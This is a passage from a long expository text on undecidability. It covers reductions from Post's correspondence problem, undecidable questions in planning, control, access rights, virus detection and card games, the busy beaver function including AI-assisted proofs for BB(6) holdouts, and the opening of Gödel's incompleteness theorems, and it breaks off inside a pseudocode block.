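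The construction described so far fails the check in step 4, because a copying tile with 0 on both top and bottom is a solution by itself, whatever the machine does. The full proof adds extra marks to the strings so that only the starting tile can come first.

Even published proofs can have gaps in this direction. Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that the problem is undecidable with five tiles. (It is decidable with two, and the cases of three and four still seem to be open.) Neary's tiles imitate a machine that repeatedly removes letters from the front of a word and adds others at the end, and the closing tile is meant to fit only once the machine has halted. Halava (2026), in *A detailed verification of Neary's PCP(5) construction*, points out that the original closing tile, whose top ends in four 1s, can also match the beginning of a string from an unfinished run. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic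 Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, repairs this with a tile that has more 1s in a row than any unfinished run can produce. Halava proved both directions with the longer tile and checked the reduction in the proof checker Lean.

Rote needed the five-tile result for another reduction, from Post's problem to a question about machines that move at random between a finite number of states. Translating fewer tiles helps keep the number of states small.

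A small change to Post's problem can require an entirely new proof. In a free group, every letter has an inverse that cancels it, so strings can match in ways that do not correspond to any run of a machine. *The Post Correspondence Problem for free groups is undecidable* (Carvalho, 2026) proved that this version is undecidable, which had been a long-standing open question.

Experts can also be wrong for a long time about whether a problem is decidable. The logic of bunched implications, from the late 1990s, combines two logics that are each decidable. For more than twenty years researchers believed that the combination was decidable too, and several published mistaken proofs. In 2026 Galatos, Jipsen, Knudstorp and Ramanayake gave two proofs that it is undecidable, one by reduction from a tiling problem and the other from a simple type of counting machine. Larchey-Wendling, in *The logic of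 Bunched Implications is undecidable, mechanized in Rocq*, adapted the second proof so that a computer could check it.

### Common mistakes

A common error is to reduce in the wrong direction. Given a number n, we can write a program that tries every divisor from 2 to n − 1, halts if it finds one and otherwise loops forever. This correctly translates "is n composite?" into a halting question, but it shows only that an algorithm for halting would be one way to answer the question, not that the question is undecidable. A valid proof starts from an arbitrary program and input (or an arbitrary set of Post's tiles) and converts them into an instance of the new problem. An argument that starts from the new problem and ends with "so we would have to solve the halting problem" is probably the wrong way round.

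People also mistakenly apply Rice's theorem to properties of a program's text. An algorithm can determine whether a C program contains a goto statement, which makes the program jump to another line, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether the program ever executes that statement. A property is not semantic if two programs compute the same outputs and only one of them has the property. Rice's theorem does not apply to such a property, so a claim that it is undecidable needs its own reduction.

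Another mistake is to call a single instance undecidable, as in "it is undecidable whether our flight software ever stops". That question is about one program, and only a problem with infinitely many instances can be undecidable.

A problem with infinitely many instances can be decidable even if nobody knows which algorithm decides it. Bagnara and colleagues give the example of determining, for any number x, whether the decimal digits of π contain at least x fives in a row. If π contains runs of fives of every length, the correct algorithm always answers "yes". If the longest run has length k, the correct algorithm answers "yes" when x is at most k and "no" otherwise. The problem is decidable because one of these algorithms is correct, although nobody knows which one.

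## Undecidable questions in planning, control, security and games

Researchers have used reductions to show that several questions about automated decisions are undecidable. Most of these proofs replace a Turing machine's tape with an ordinary part of the system, such as the digits of a probability, the reading on a clock, a chain of user accounts or a row of cards on a table. For each question, a closely related one is decidable.

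### Planning with a hidden state

A robot whose actions have random effects and which cannot observe what state it is in can only follow a fixed list of actions as its plan. Its designer knows the probability of every effect and asks whether some plan, of any length, reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this problem undecidable. The general problem for robots with sensors is also undecidable, because it includes robots whose sensors always show the same reading. The difficulty, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out, is that nobody can say in advance how long a successful plan might have to be.

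The mathematical model of such a robot is a probabilistic finite automaton. It has a finite number of states, and each action has a table of probabilities for moving between them. But the probability of being in a particular state can have any number of digits, and those digits can store information. Take a hidden switch that starts in the "off" position, and two actions:

| Action | If the switch is off, chance that it turns on | If the switch is on, chance that it stays on |
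|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If p is the probability that the switch is on, action 1 changes it to (p + 1)/10 and action 2 changes it to (p + 2)/10. Starting from p = 0, the actions 1, 2, 2 change the probability to 0.1, then 0.21, then 0.221. The digits after the decimal point list all the actions, with the latest first.

This is enough to translate Post's tiles into a planning problem. We write 1 for every 0 on the tiles and 2 for every 1, and turn each tile into an action. One switch records the top strings and another records the bottom strings, so if the robot lays the tiles from right to left, the probabilities x and y that the two switches are on spell out the two rows. We also give each switch an independent copy. When the robot stops, after at least one tile, it succeeds or fails by lottery:

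- With probability ¼, it succeeds unless the top switch and its copy are both on.
- With probability ¼, it succeeds unless the bottom switch and its copy are both on.
- With probability ½, it succeeds if the top and bottom switches are both on.

The total probability of success is ¼(1 − x²) + ¼(1 − y²) + ½xy, which equals ½ − ¼(x − y)². This is ½ if the rows match and less if they do not. So a plan that succeeds with probability at least ½ exists exactly when the tiles have a solution. (To get "more than ½", we can add a tiny bonus that shrinks with every action.)

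The problem is semidecidable, since a program can calculate the success probability of every plan in order of length and will find a good enough one if it exists. It remains undecidable even when the system is small and known in advance. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, proved this for one fixed automaton with 11 states, in which only the starting probabilities vary. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* reduced the number of states to seven, with five actions.

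A fixed horizon, meaning a limit on the number of steps, makes the problem decidable because it leaves only finitely many plans, though there may still be far too many to check. A robot with two actions and two possible sensor readings has 2¹⁰²³ ten-step plans, since its choice at each step can depend on everything it has observed. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, give a much faster method that finds nearly optimal plans when the sensors are informative enough, a condition that is quick to check.

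Discounting has a similar effect to a fixed horizon. Suppose the robot earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts 5% less than the one before. The steps after the first 149 then add less than 0.01 to the total, so solving the 149-step problem gives the best achievable value to within 0.01. It is still undecidable whether the best achievable value exceeds an exact threshold.

### Choosing sensors and planning for teams

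A designer may also have to choose what the robot can observe. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) studies a version of this problem with at most B different sensor readings. It is undecidable in general whether some way of assigning readings to states keeps the expected cost at or below a threshold. If B is large enough to give every state its own reading, the robot can always identify its state, and standard methods can calculate the lowest expected cost.

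With several agents, a plan may depend on who knows what. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) studies actions that change only what the agents know. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists, even if the conditions for acting mention only what agents know about the facts, not what they know about one another's knowledge. The proof again uses Post's tiles, with the agents' growing state of knowledge representing the row of tiles. The problem becomes decidable if the plan's length is limited, or if no two of the conditions can hold at once, which stops the state of knowledge from growing indefinitely.

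### Systems that mix switching and continuous motion

A control program switches between a finite number of modes while water levels, temperatures and clocks change continuously. Engineers model the program and these changing quantities together as a hybrid automaton and ask whether it can ever reach an unsafe state, such as an overflowing tank. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998; first presented in 1995) identifies a large class of hybrid automata for which this question is decidable.

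One of their examples is a tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second or rises by 1 to 3 cm per second, depending on a valve. Systems in the decidable class meet three conditions:

- In each mode, the rate of every variable stays within a fixed range.
- The program never compares two variables with each other.
- Whenever a variable's range of rates changes, the variable restarts from a value that does not depend on its past.

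A tank can meet the third condition even though turning a valve does not reset the water level. If the valve turns only when the level is exactly 10 cm, "restart at 10 cm" changes nothing. If a timer turns the valve, the level at that moment depends on what happened before, and the tank falls outside the class. The algorithm for the class tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each variable. It may need exponential time, but it always finishes.

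Without the third condition, the problem is undecidable even if every variable is an ordinary clock except for one stopwatch, which a program can pause and restart. An engineer might use a stopwatch to measure a pump's total running time.

In the proof, the automaton imitates a program with two whole-number counters, which the program can raise by 1, lower by 1 or test for zero. Such programs can do anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm decides whether they halt. In the easiest version to follow, the extra variable z runs at speed 1 or 2. The automaton stores each counter as a clock reading: 2 seconds for 0, 1 second for 1, ½ for 2, ¼ for 3 and so on. Lowering a counter by 1 therefore means doubling its reading.

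Suppose clock c reads ½ at the start of a four-second round, and c and z return to zero whenever they reach 4. In the first round, c returns to zero after 3.5 seconds, and the automaton starts z from zero at that moment, at speed 2. When the round ends, c reads ½ again and z reads 1. In the second round, z runs at speed 1 and reaches 4 after 3 seconds. The automaton then resets c to zero, so c reads 1 at the end of the round. Its reading has doubled, which lowers the counter from 2 to 1. If z instead runs at speed 1 in the first round and at speed 2 in the second, with a limit of 8 at the higher speed, the reading halves and the counter rises.

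These variables never become large, so limiting their range would not make the problem decidable. The proof needs unlimited precision. For example, a clock reading of about two trillionths of a second represents a counter value of 40.

### Switching between two matrices

Many controllers update a list of numbers, such as errors in position and speed, by multiplying it by a matrix at each step. If the controller can switch between several matrices, its state at the next step is

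xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ

where Aₜ is the matrix in use at step t. The order of switching may be unpredictable, for example because some messages arrive late. The engineer then needs to know whether the state stays bounded in every possible order.

Testing each matrix separately is not enough. Let A turn (u, v) into (2v, 0), and let B turn (u, v) into (0, 2u). Applying either one twice in a row gives (0, 0). But starting from (1, 0), B gives (0, 2) and then A gives (4, 0), so alternating them multiplies the state by 4 every two steps.

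Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of matrices with rational entries, whether all their products stay bounded. They started from the problem of planning without observations, in which each action's table of probabilities is a matrix. They added a matrix that sends the automaton from a goal state back to the start and divides by the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and some plan succeeds with probability 0.6, following the plan and restarting multiplies the starting probabilities by at least 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Repeating this makes the product grow without limit. If no plan beats the threshold, all products stay below a fixed size. A standard construction packs these matrices into two larger ones. Blondel and Canterini (2003), in *Undecidable Problems for Probabilistic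 Automata of Fixed Dimension*, showed that the problem is undecidable even for pairs of 47 × 47 matrices.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis extended the result to systems that switch between two matrices by a fixed rule, rather than randomly or under an adversary's control. These systems use one matrix when a certain weighted sum of the state is negative and the other when it is not.

The problem is decidable for a single matrix, and for any finite set of matrices whose entries are whole numbers. In practice, it is more useful to approximate the joint spectral radius, which is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any order of switching can produce. For A and B above, it is 2. If the radius is below 1, the state always shrinks to zero, and if it is above 1, some order makes the state grow without limit. A program can calculate upper and lower bounds arbitrarily close to the radius. It will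 therefore eventually determine whether the radius is below or above 1, and it runs forever only if the radius is exactly 1.

An engineer can avoid that case with a safety margin. If we calculate the radius to within 0.01 and reject every design whose estimate is above 0.98, we always get an answer and never accept an unstable design. We also reject some stable designs whose radius is close to 1. The calculation can be slow, but checking only repeating schedules such as ABAB… is not a safe substitute. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov proved in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable* that there are two 2 × 2 matrices for which every repeating schedule drives the state to zero and some other schedule does not.

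### Whether an access right can leak

An operating system can record permissions in a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each file. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled changes to this table as short commands. One command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it, and others might create new files or users. A right leaks if some sequence of commands enters it in a cell that did not contain it before. An administrator sharing a file would like to know whether the right to read it could later reach someone untrustworthy.

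No algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a right can leak. In the proof, a chain of users represents a Turing machine's tape, with each user owning the next. The rights that users have over themselves represent the symbols on the squares, and one more such right marks the machine's state and the position of its head. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights. When the head moves past the end of the chain, a command creates a new user. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine halts.

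If commands cannot create anything, the table has a fixed size and only finitely many possible contents, so the problem is decidable, although it may take exponential time. It is also decidable if every command makes only one change. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected an error in the original analysis of this case. Harrison and colleagues admitted that systems limited to one change per command are "not terribly realistic", because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the problem remains undecidable even if commands cannot take rights away.

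A designer can choose a more limited set of commands from the start. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes one such system, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder also published in 1976. An algorithm can settle the question for this system in time proportional to its size. Harrison and colleagues thought their own theorem should not discourage anyone from verifying individual systems or restricted classes of them.

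### Perfect virus detection

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. A perfect detector would take any program and report correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen's proof that no such detector exists, first written down in 1984, works like the program contrary. Given a detector D, an attacker can write a program that runs D on its own text and infects other programs only if D reports that it is harmless, so D is wrong about this program whatever it reports.

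Detecting one known virus is easy. Cohen's sample virus begins every file it infects with the line 1234567, so a program can refuse to run any file with that first line. An attacker who knows about the check can change the line to 123456. Cohen concluded that defenders may have to accept some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number of them. The alternative to detection is to prevent any program from altering another, so that a virus cannot spread. But this also rules out useful software, such as a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which is a virus under Cohen's definition.

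The same limit affects other tasks in malware analysis. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several, including detecting whether a program unpacks hidden code as it runs and whether it waits for a trigger before doing damage. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that the sensible response is to redefine the problem.

### A card game that no algorithm can referee

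Most board games are decidable because a board of fixed size has only finitely many positions. The card game Magic: The Gathering has no such limit, since its rules allow any number of creature tokens and a token's strength can be any whole number. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) uses this to build a universal Turing machine out of cards. Once the machine is running, neither player has any choices left. One player wins if the machine halts. If it never halts, the game is stuck in a loop, which the rules treat as a draw. So no algorithm can determine the outcome of every position, even when every remaining move is forced.

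Each token represents a square of the tape. Its creature type gives the symbol, its colour shows which side of the head it is on, and its toughness gives its distance from the head, starting at 2 for the scanned square. On the first turn of each cycle, Alice has to play a card that lowers every creature's toughness by 2, which kills only the token on the scanned square. Other cards, whose text the players have altered during the game, encode the machine's rules. One creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies, which means "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left". More cards then adjust the toughness of the remaining tokens to move the tape.

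A player could set all this up with a legal 60-card tournament deck and a very lucky draw. Whether Alice wins such a game within the next thousand turns is decidable, since we can play them out. Finding the winner can be even harder when the players have real choices. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) adds a way for players to choose numbers and put them on the tape, which makes the problem harder than the halting problem. Other games can also imitate Turing machines, including the trading card game in *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026).

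### Unlimited memory and exact values

Virus detection, like halting, is an undecidable question about programs. The other problems are undecidable only if memory can grow without limit and the question covers an unlimited time. In access control and Magic, the memory is a growing number of objects, and capping that number makes the question decidable. In the problems about robots, clocks and matrices, the number of states or variables can be small and fixed, because the memory is in the digits of exact values.

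Asking for a less exact answer works well for matrices, but not for robots that have unlimited time. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that approximate versions of their problem are undecidable too. Even if we know that either some plan almost always succeeds or every plan almost always fails, no algorithm can tell in every case which is true. This is because a long plan can repeat the same test many times, turning a tiny difference in probability into a large one. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable.

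## Rado's busy beaver function and time limits that no rule can compute

We could settle the halting problem by running programs if we could work out how many steps to wait before concluding that a program will never stop. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined a function that gives this number for Turing machines of each size. The function has a definite value for every size, but no algorithm can compute it.

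Radó presented it as the busy beaver game, which covers every Turing machine that has n working states and uses only the symbols 0 and 1. Each machine starts on a blank tape, and Radó considered two maximum scores among those that halt. Σ(n) is the most 1s that any halting machine leaves on the tape, and S(n) is the most steps that any halting machine takes. Most people now write S(n) as BB(n), although some older papers use BB(n) for the number of 1s. The two-state machine traced earlier halts after six steps with four 1s on the tape, and no two-state machine beats either score.

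BB(n) exists for every n because there are only finitely many n-state machines. A table for n states has 2n entries. Each entry either halts the machine or gives one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of n states, which makes 4n + 1 possibilities. So there are 9⁴ = 6,561 tables for two states, and 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, for five.

The values for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Shen Lin and Radó proved the value for three states in the 1960s. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of that value in 1983. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof for five states.

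### Why BB outgrows every computable function

For any computable function f, including 2ⁿ and others that grow far faster, BB(n) is larger than f(n) for every n from some point on.

To prove it, let g(n) be the largest of the values f(1), f(2), …, f(n). Then g is also computable, it never decreases, and g(n) is at least f(n). For any number m, we can build a Turing machine in two parts:

1. The first part has m states. Each writes a single 1, moves right and passes to the next, so together they leave m 1s on the tape.
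2. The second part counts those 1s, works out g(2m), writes that many 1s on a fresh stretch of tape and halts.

The second part follows the same instructions whatever m is, so it has a fixed number of states, c, and the whole machine has m + c states. It takes m steps to write the first block of 1s and at least g(2m) more to write the second, so it halts after more than g(2m) steps. Therefore BB(m + c) > g(2m).

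Now suppose that m is at least c. Then 2m is at least m + c, and because g never decreases, g(2m) is at least g(m + c), which is at least f(m + c). So BB(m + c) > f(m + c), which means that BB(n) > f(n) for every n from 2c upwards. If the second part needs 100 states, for example, BB(n) exceeds f(n) from n = 200 at the latest.

BB itself cannot be computable, because it would then eventually have to be larger than itself.

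### A time limit for every program

Many automated systems stop a program that has run for too long. Suppose an engineer wants a rule that sets the time limit from the program's size, so that every program of that size that would finish has time to do so. A suitable limit exists for each size, because there are only finitely many programs with, say, 500 characters, and so there is a longest running time among those that finish.

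No computable rule T can give, for every size n, a time limit T(n) long enough for every program of that size that needs no input and eventually halts. If one could, we could decide whether any program P halts on any input x. We would write x into the text of P to get a program that needs no input, compute T(n) for the new program's size n, and run it for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would. No algorithm can decide halting for every program and input, so T cannot be computable.

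A rule that reads the whole program, instead of just its size, could choose a sensible limit for many programs. But it could not always choose a long enough one, because running each program up to its limit would then decide whether it halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

This argument shows only that a computable rule must sometimes fail. The growth theorem shows that if the rule sets its limit T(n) from the number of states n, then T(n) stays below BB(n) from some size on. At every size from there on, the rule fails by stopping at least one machine that would have halted if left to run longer.

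The search for BB(5) shows how misleading extrapolation can be. The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In a competition at the University of Dortmund in 1983, Uwe Schult produced a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps, which exceeds even a limit of 100,000 that might have looked generous given the earlier values. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, far more than the million that would have looked like a safe limit after Schult's result.

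A time limit still guarantees that the system regains control, but a program that exceeds it may have been about to finish. If memory is limited too, a long enough time limit can show whether the program will ever halt. An n-state machine that can use only s squares of tape has at most n × s × 2ˢ configurations, so after that many steps it has either halted or started to repeat itself. For five states and 20 squares, this limit is about 105 million steps.

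### Settling BB(5)

It is easy to find lower bounds for BB(n) by running all the n-state machines side by side and recording the longest run that has ended so far. The record eventually reaches BB(n) and never changes again, but no general method can determine when this has happened. Marxen and Buntrock's machine set the final record for five states in 1989. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this record was final, but a proof was completed in 2024.

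The proof had to show that every other five-state machine either halts within 47,176,870 steps or runs forever. Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student, founded bbchallenge in 2022 to find such a proof. Most of the contributors had no academic post.

The first task was to reduce the 16.7 trillion tables to a manageable number. The search starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing rule. It then makes a new machine for each way of filling that gap and continues with each. If a machine never reaches another gap, the remaining gaps do not matter. For example, a machine whose first rule is "write 0, move right, stay in state A" will move right forever, so one argument covers all 794 billion ways of filling in the other nine entries. The search also keeps only one machine from each group that differs only in the names of the states or in swapping left and right.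 This left 181,385,789 machines.

Contributors then wrote programs that each recognise certain kinds of behaviour, which they call deciders even though each one may answer "unknown". Blanchard and colleagues list how many machines each method settled, and the table below groups some of the methods.

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine for a while and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
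| Finding a set of configurations that the machine can never leave | 6,011,759 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Showing that it behaves like a machine already settled | 24 |
| Writing a separate proof | 13 |

The machines counted as loops include those that return to exactly the same configuration and those that repeat the same pattern further along the tape. About 48 million of the machines in the first row halted.

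The second method proves that a machine never halts by finding a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. For the earlier machine that writes 0101… as it moves right, one such set is all configurations in which the machine is in one of its two writing states and the tape is blank from the head onwards. The machine starts in one of these configurations, and each step takes it to another, so it runs forever.

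Most machines reach a set of configurations that is too complicated to describe exactly. The programs therefore look for a larger set with a simpler description, for example by tracking only which short strings of symbols can appear on the tape. If the larger set contains a halting configuration, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may never reach that configuration.

One of the 13 machines that needed separate proofs, Skelet #1, eventually falls into a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no step-by-step simulation would have found it. Skelet was the online name of Georgi Georgiev, whose program had left 43 five-state machines unsolved in 2003.

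One overlooked machine or one faulty program could have made the answer wrong. Brady's proof for four states had a similar weakness, because he settled the last cases by studying "voluminous printouts" of what the machines did. In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor known as mxdys released a proof of BB(5) for Coq, a proof checker now renamed Rocq. The proof shows that the deciders never give a wrong answer, then runs the search and the deciders inside Coq. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the theorem statement. The first version took about 13 hours to check on an ordinary laptop.

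Stérin presented the paper on 24 June 2026 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter on busy beaver research. By 14 July Marcelo Fornet had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate all of the proof except the arguments about Skelet #1 and Skelet #17 into Lean, another proof checker. BusyBeaverWiki dates the completion of the Lean version to 25 July.

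### How large BB(6) must be

Nobody knows the value of BB(6), and even the best lower bound is too large to write in ordinary notation. Mathematicians write such numbers with arrows. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 2↑↑4 is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536. Three arrows mean repeating the two-arrow operation.

In 2010 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that halts after more than 10³⁶'⁵³⁴ steps. In 2022 he found another whose running time is a tower of more than 15 tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* describes what happened in June 2025, when mxdys first announced a machine whose running time is a tower of over 10 million tens, and nine days later one that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. We can unpack this last number in stages:

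- 2↑↑2 is 4.
- 2↑↑4 is 65,536.
- 2↑↑65,536 is a tower of 65,536 twos.
- 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is the number on the previous line.

No computer could run this machine to the end. Researchers instead prove general rules for how the tape changes over many steps, then apply them. The next rule to apply may depend, for example, on the remainder when an enormous number is divided by 3. Researchers can often find this remainder without writing the number out. For instance, 2 raised to any even power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

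We can now decide whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps. The corresponding limit for six-state machines, BB(6), is hard to find, and it would be useless in practice even if we knew it, because we could not wait that long.

### Antihydra

A larger obstacle is a six-state machine that mxdys found in June 2024 and that the group calls Antihydra. It halts exactly when this short program does:

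```
x = 8
balance = 0
while balance >= 0:
    if x % 2 == 0:           # x is even
        balance = balance + 2
    else:                    # x is odd
        balance = balance - 1
    x = x + x // 2           # add half of x, rounded down
```

The program stops if at some point it has met more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. It begins like this:

| x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
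|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance after x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

If odd and even numbers turned up like heads and tails, the balance would rise by ½ per step on average, and it would probably never fall below zero. We can calculate the chance. Let p be the probability that the balance ever drops to one less than its present value. Half the time the next number is odd and this happens at once. Otherwise the balance goes up by 2 and then has to come down by 3, which has probability p³. So

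p = ½ + ½p³

Because the balance tends to rise, the correct solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To halt, the program has to lose its whole balance plus one more, and simulations have taken the balance past a billion. Blanchard and colleagues put the remaining chance of halting at 0.618 to the power 1,073,720,885, which is less than 1 in 10²²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

This is overwhelming evidence by everyday standards, but it does not prove that Antihydra runs forever. The numbers 8, 12, 18, 27 and so on follow a fixed rule, and nobody has proved that their odd and even members are mixed as evenly as coin tosses. Some poor models of this kind have given a 100% chance of halting for machines that people later proved never halt.

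The Collatz problem is difficult for the same reason. We take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. From 6, for instance, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Halving is frequent enough that the numbers should shrink on average, but a proof has to rule out every exception, including a starting number whose sequence contains so many odd terms that it never reaches 1. In both problems, the next step depends on whether the current number is odd or even, and multiplying by 3 makes the pattern of odd and even numbers very hard to predict.

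Antihydra resembles the Collatz problem, but a proof of the Collatz conjecture would not automatically settle whether Antihydra halts. Proving the value of BB(6) would settle it, at least in principle, because Antihydra must either halt within that many steps or run forever. Other six-state machines lead to similar puzzles. One starts with the pair (1, 2) and repeatedly replaces (a, b) with (a − b, 4b + 2) if a is at least b, and with (2a + 1, b − a) otherwise. It halts if the two numbers are ever equal. The first five pairs are (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4) and (1, 18). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists the machine as unsolved.

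### Holdouts and the part AI has played

The search for BB(6) covers about 33 billion machines, and only a few hundred are left as holdouts, machines whose halting nobody has yet proved or disproved. The newest list, which mxdys released on 30 October 2026, has 608. It counts machines as one if settling one of them settles the others; counted separately, there are 1,303. BusyBeaverWiki gives these earlier totals for the year:

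| Date in 2026 | Holdouts |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1,314 |
| 28 February | 1,214 |
| 25 March | 1,161 |
| 29 April | 1,104 |
| 29 June | 1,094 |
| 31 August | 999 |
| 30 September | 797 |
| 30 October | 608 |

The drop in April came mostly from noticing that some machines were equivalent to others. In the two months from the end of August, 391 machines came off the list, more than in the previous seven months.

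AI was a large part of the reason, according to the September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*. In August mxdys used a language model to write proofs for 20 holdouts. Rocq had confirmed only two of these proofs when the August issue came out, but by 4 September mxdys had solved all 16 machines in the largest group. The model also wrote 32 other Rocq proofs and helped find settings that let existing deciders settle ten more machines.

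People still did some of the work without AI, for example by simulating machines until they halted, and the published totals do not show how many of the 706 removals since January were due to AI. AI's contribution is clearer for machines with two states and five symbols, where contributors used GPT-6 and another AI system, Aristotle, to produce 22 proofs in Lean, which cut the number of holdouts from 59 to 37. On 3 November mxdys confirmed all 22 in Rocq.

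These problems suit AI unusually well. Each holdout is a short, exact question, and a proof checker can reject a faulty answer without anyone reading it. Models have also become much better at this kind of proof. Blanchard and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI systems had proved 58% of the first 100 lemmas (intermediate results) in the Coq proof of BB(4). In February 2026, Stérin reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of 260 without human help beyond the prompt. Those lemmas already had published proofs that a model might have seen in training, so the new proofs for holdouts are stronger evidence of what AI can do.

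It may still be a long way from 608 to zero. The list includes Antihydra and more than a dozen other machines with Collatz-like behaviour, one of which has an estimated two-in-five chance of halting. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). They admit that they are continuing a tradition of such predictions, and Brady's prediction about BB(5) was wrong. But they have a more specific reason for pessimism than Brady had, because they can name the machines that block a proof.

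### Why more solved cases do not make BB computable

A program can look up the five known values of BB in a table, and if somebody proves the value of BB(6), a programmer can add it. The theorem means only that no single program gives the correct value for every n.

So far, larger machines have needed new methods. In May 2024, mxdys ran the BB(5) deciders on 181,851 unsolved six-state machines, and 35,788 remained unsolved. Contributors have since written stronger programs and many individual proofs, but none of these methods works for machines of every size, because one that did could be used to decide halting, which no algorithm can do.

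The same limit applies to AI, because a language model with fixed weights is an algorithm, as is any fixed program that runs it repeatedly and checks its proofs. Even with unlimited time and memory, such a system could not correctly determine for every Turing machine whether it halts. But this does not show which machines it would fail on, and it gives no reason to think that Antihydra or any other current holdout is one of them.

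The questions also become harder as machines grow. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so proving the value of BB(25) would in principle settle the conjecture. For some machines with a few hundred states, the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle whether the machine halts, assuming those axioms are consistent. More generally, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, any fixed set of axioms can prove the value of BB(n) only up to some largest n.

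## Gödel's theorems and what a fixed set of axioms cannot prove

A cautious designer might build an installer that accepts an update only after proving that the update never sends the user's files elsewhere. If the installer's axioms are true, it never accepts a harmful update. But whatever true axioms the designer chooses, the installer will never accept some harmless updates, because no proof from those axioms shows that they are harmless. This follows from the first of two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

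A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact language. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives Hilbert's definition, in which each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". The list proves its last statement.

A program can check a proof line by line if it can recognise the axioms. Mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics from the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but they follow a few fixed patterns, so a program can recognise them. The program can therefore also list all the proofs from ZFC one after another, as Turing's machine did for first-order logic.

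### The first theorem from the halting problem

In its modern form, the first incompleteness theorem applies to any set of axioms T that meets three conditions:

- A program can recognise the axioms.
- T is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- T includes enough arithmetic to describe the run of a Turing machine. Basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers are enough.

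For any such T, there is a statement about whole numbers that T neither proves nor disproves.

The theorem needs all three conditions. If every true statement about whole numbers were an axiom, the axioms would prove or disprove every such statement, but no program could tell which statements were axioms. An inconsistent set of axioms proves every statement. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a set of axioms for addition without multiplication proves or disproves every statement in its language.

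The halting theorem gives a quick proof if we assume a little more, namely that T is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Suppose that T proved every true statement of the form "machine M never halts". We could then decide halting as follows:

```
def halts(M):
    for n in 1, 2, 3, ...:
        if M stops within n steps:
            return True
        if the nth proof in T proves "M never halts":
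            return False
```

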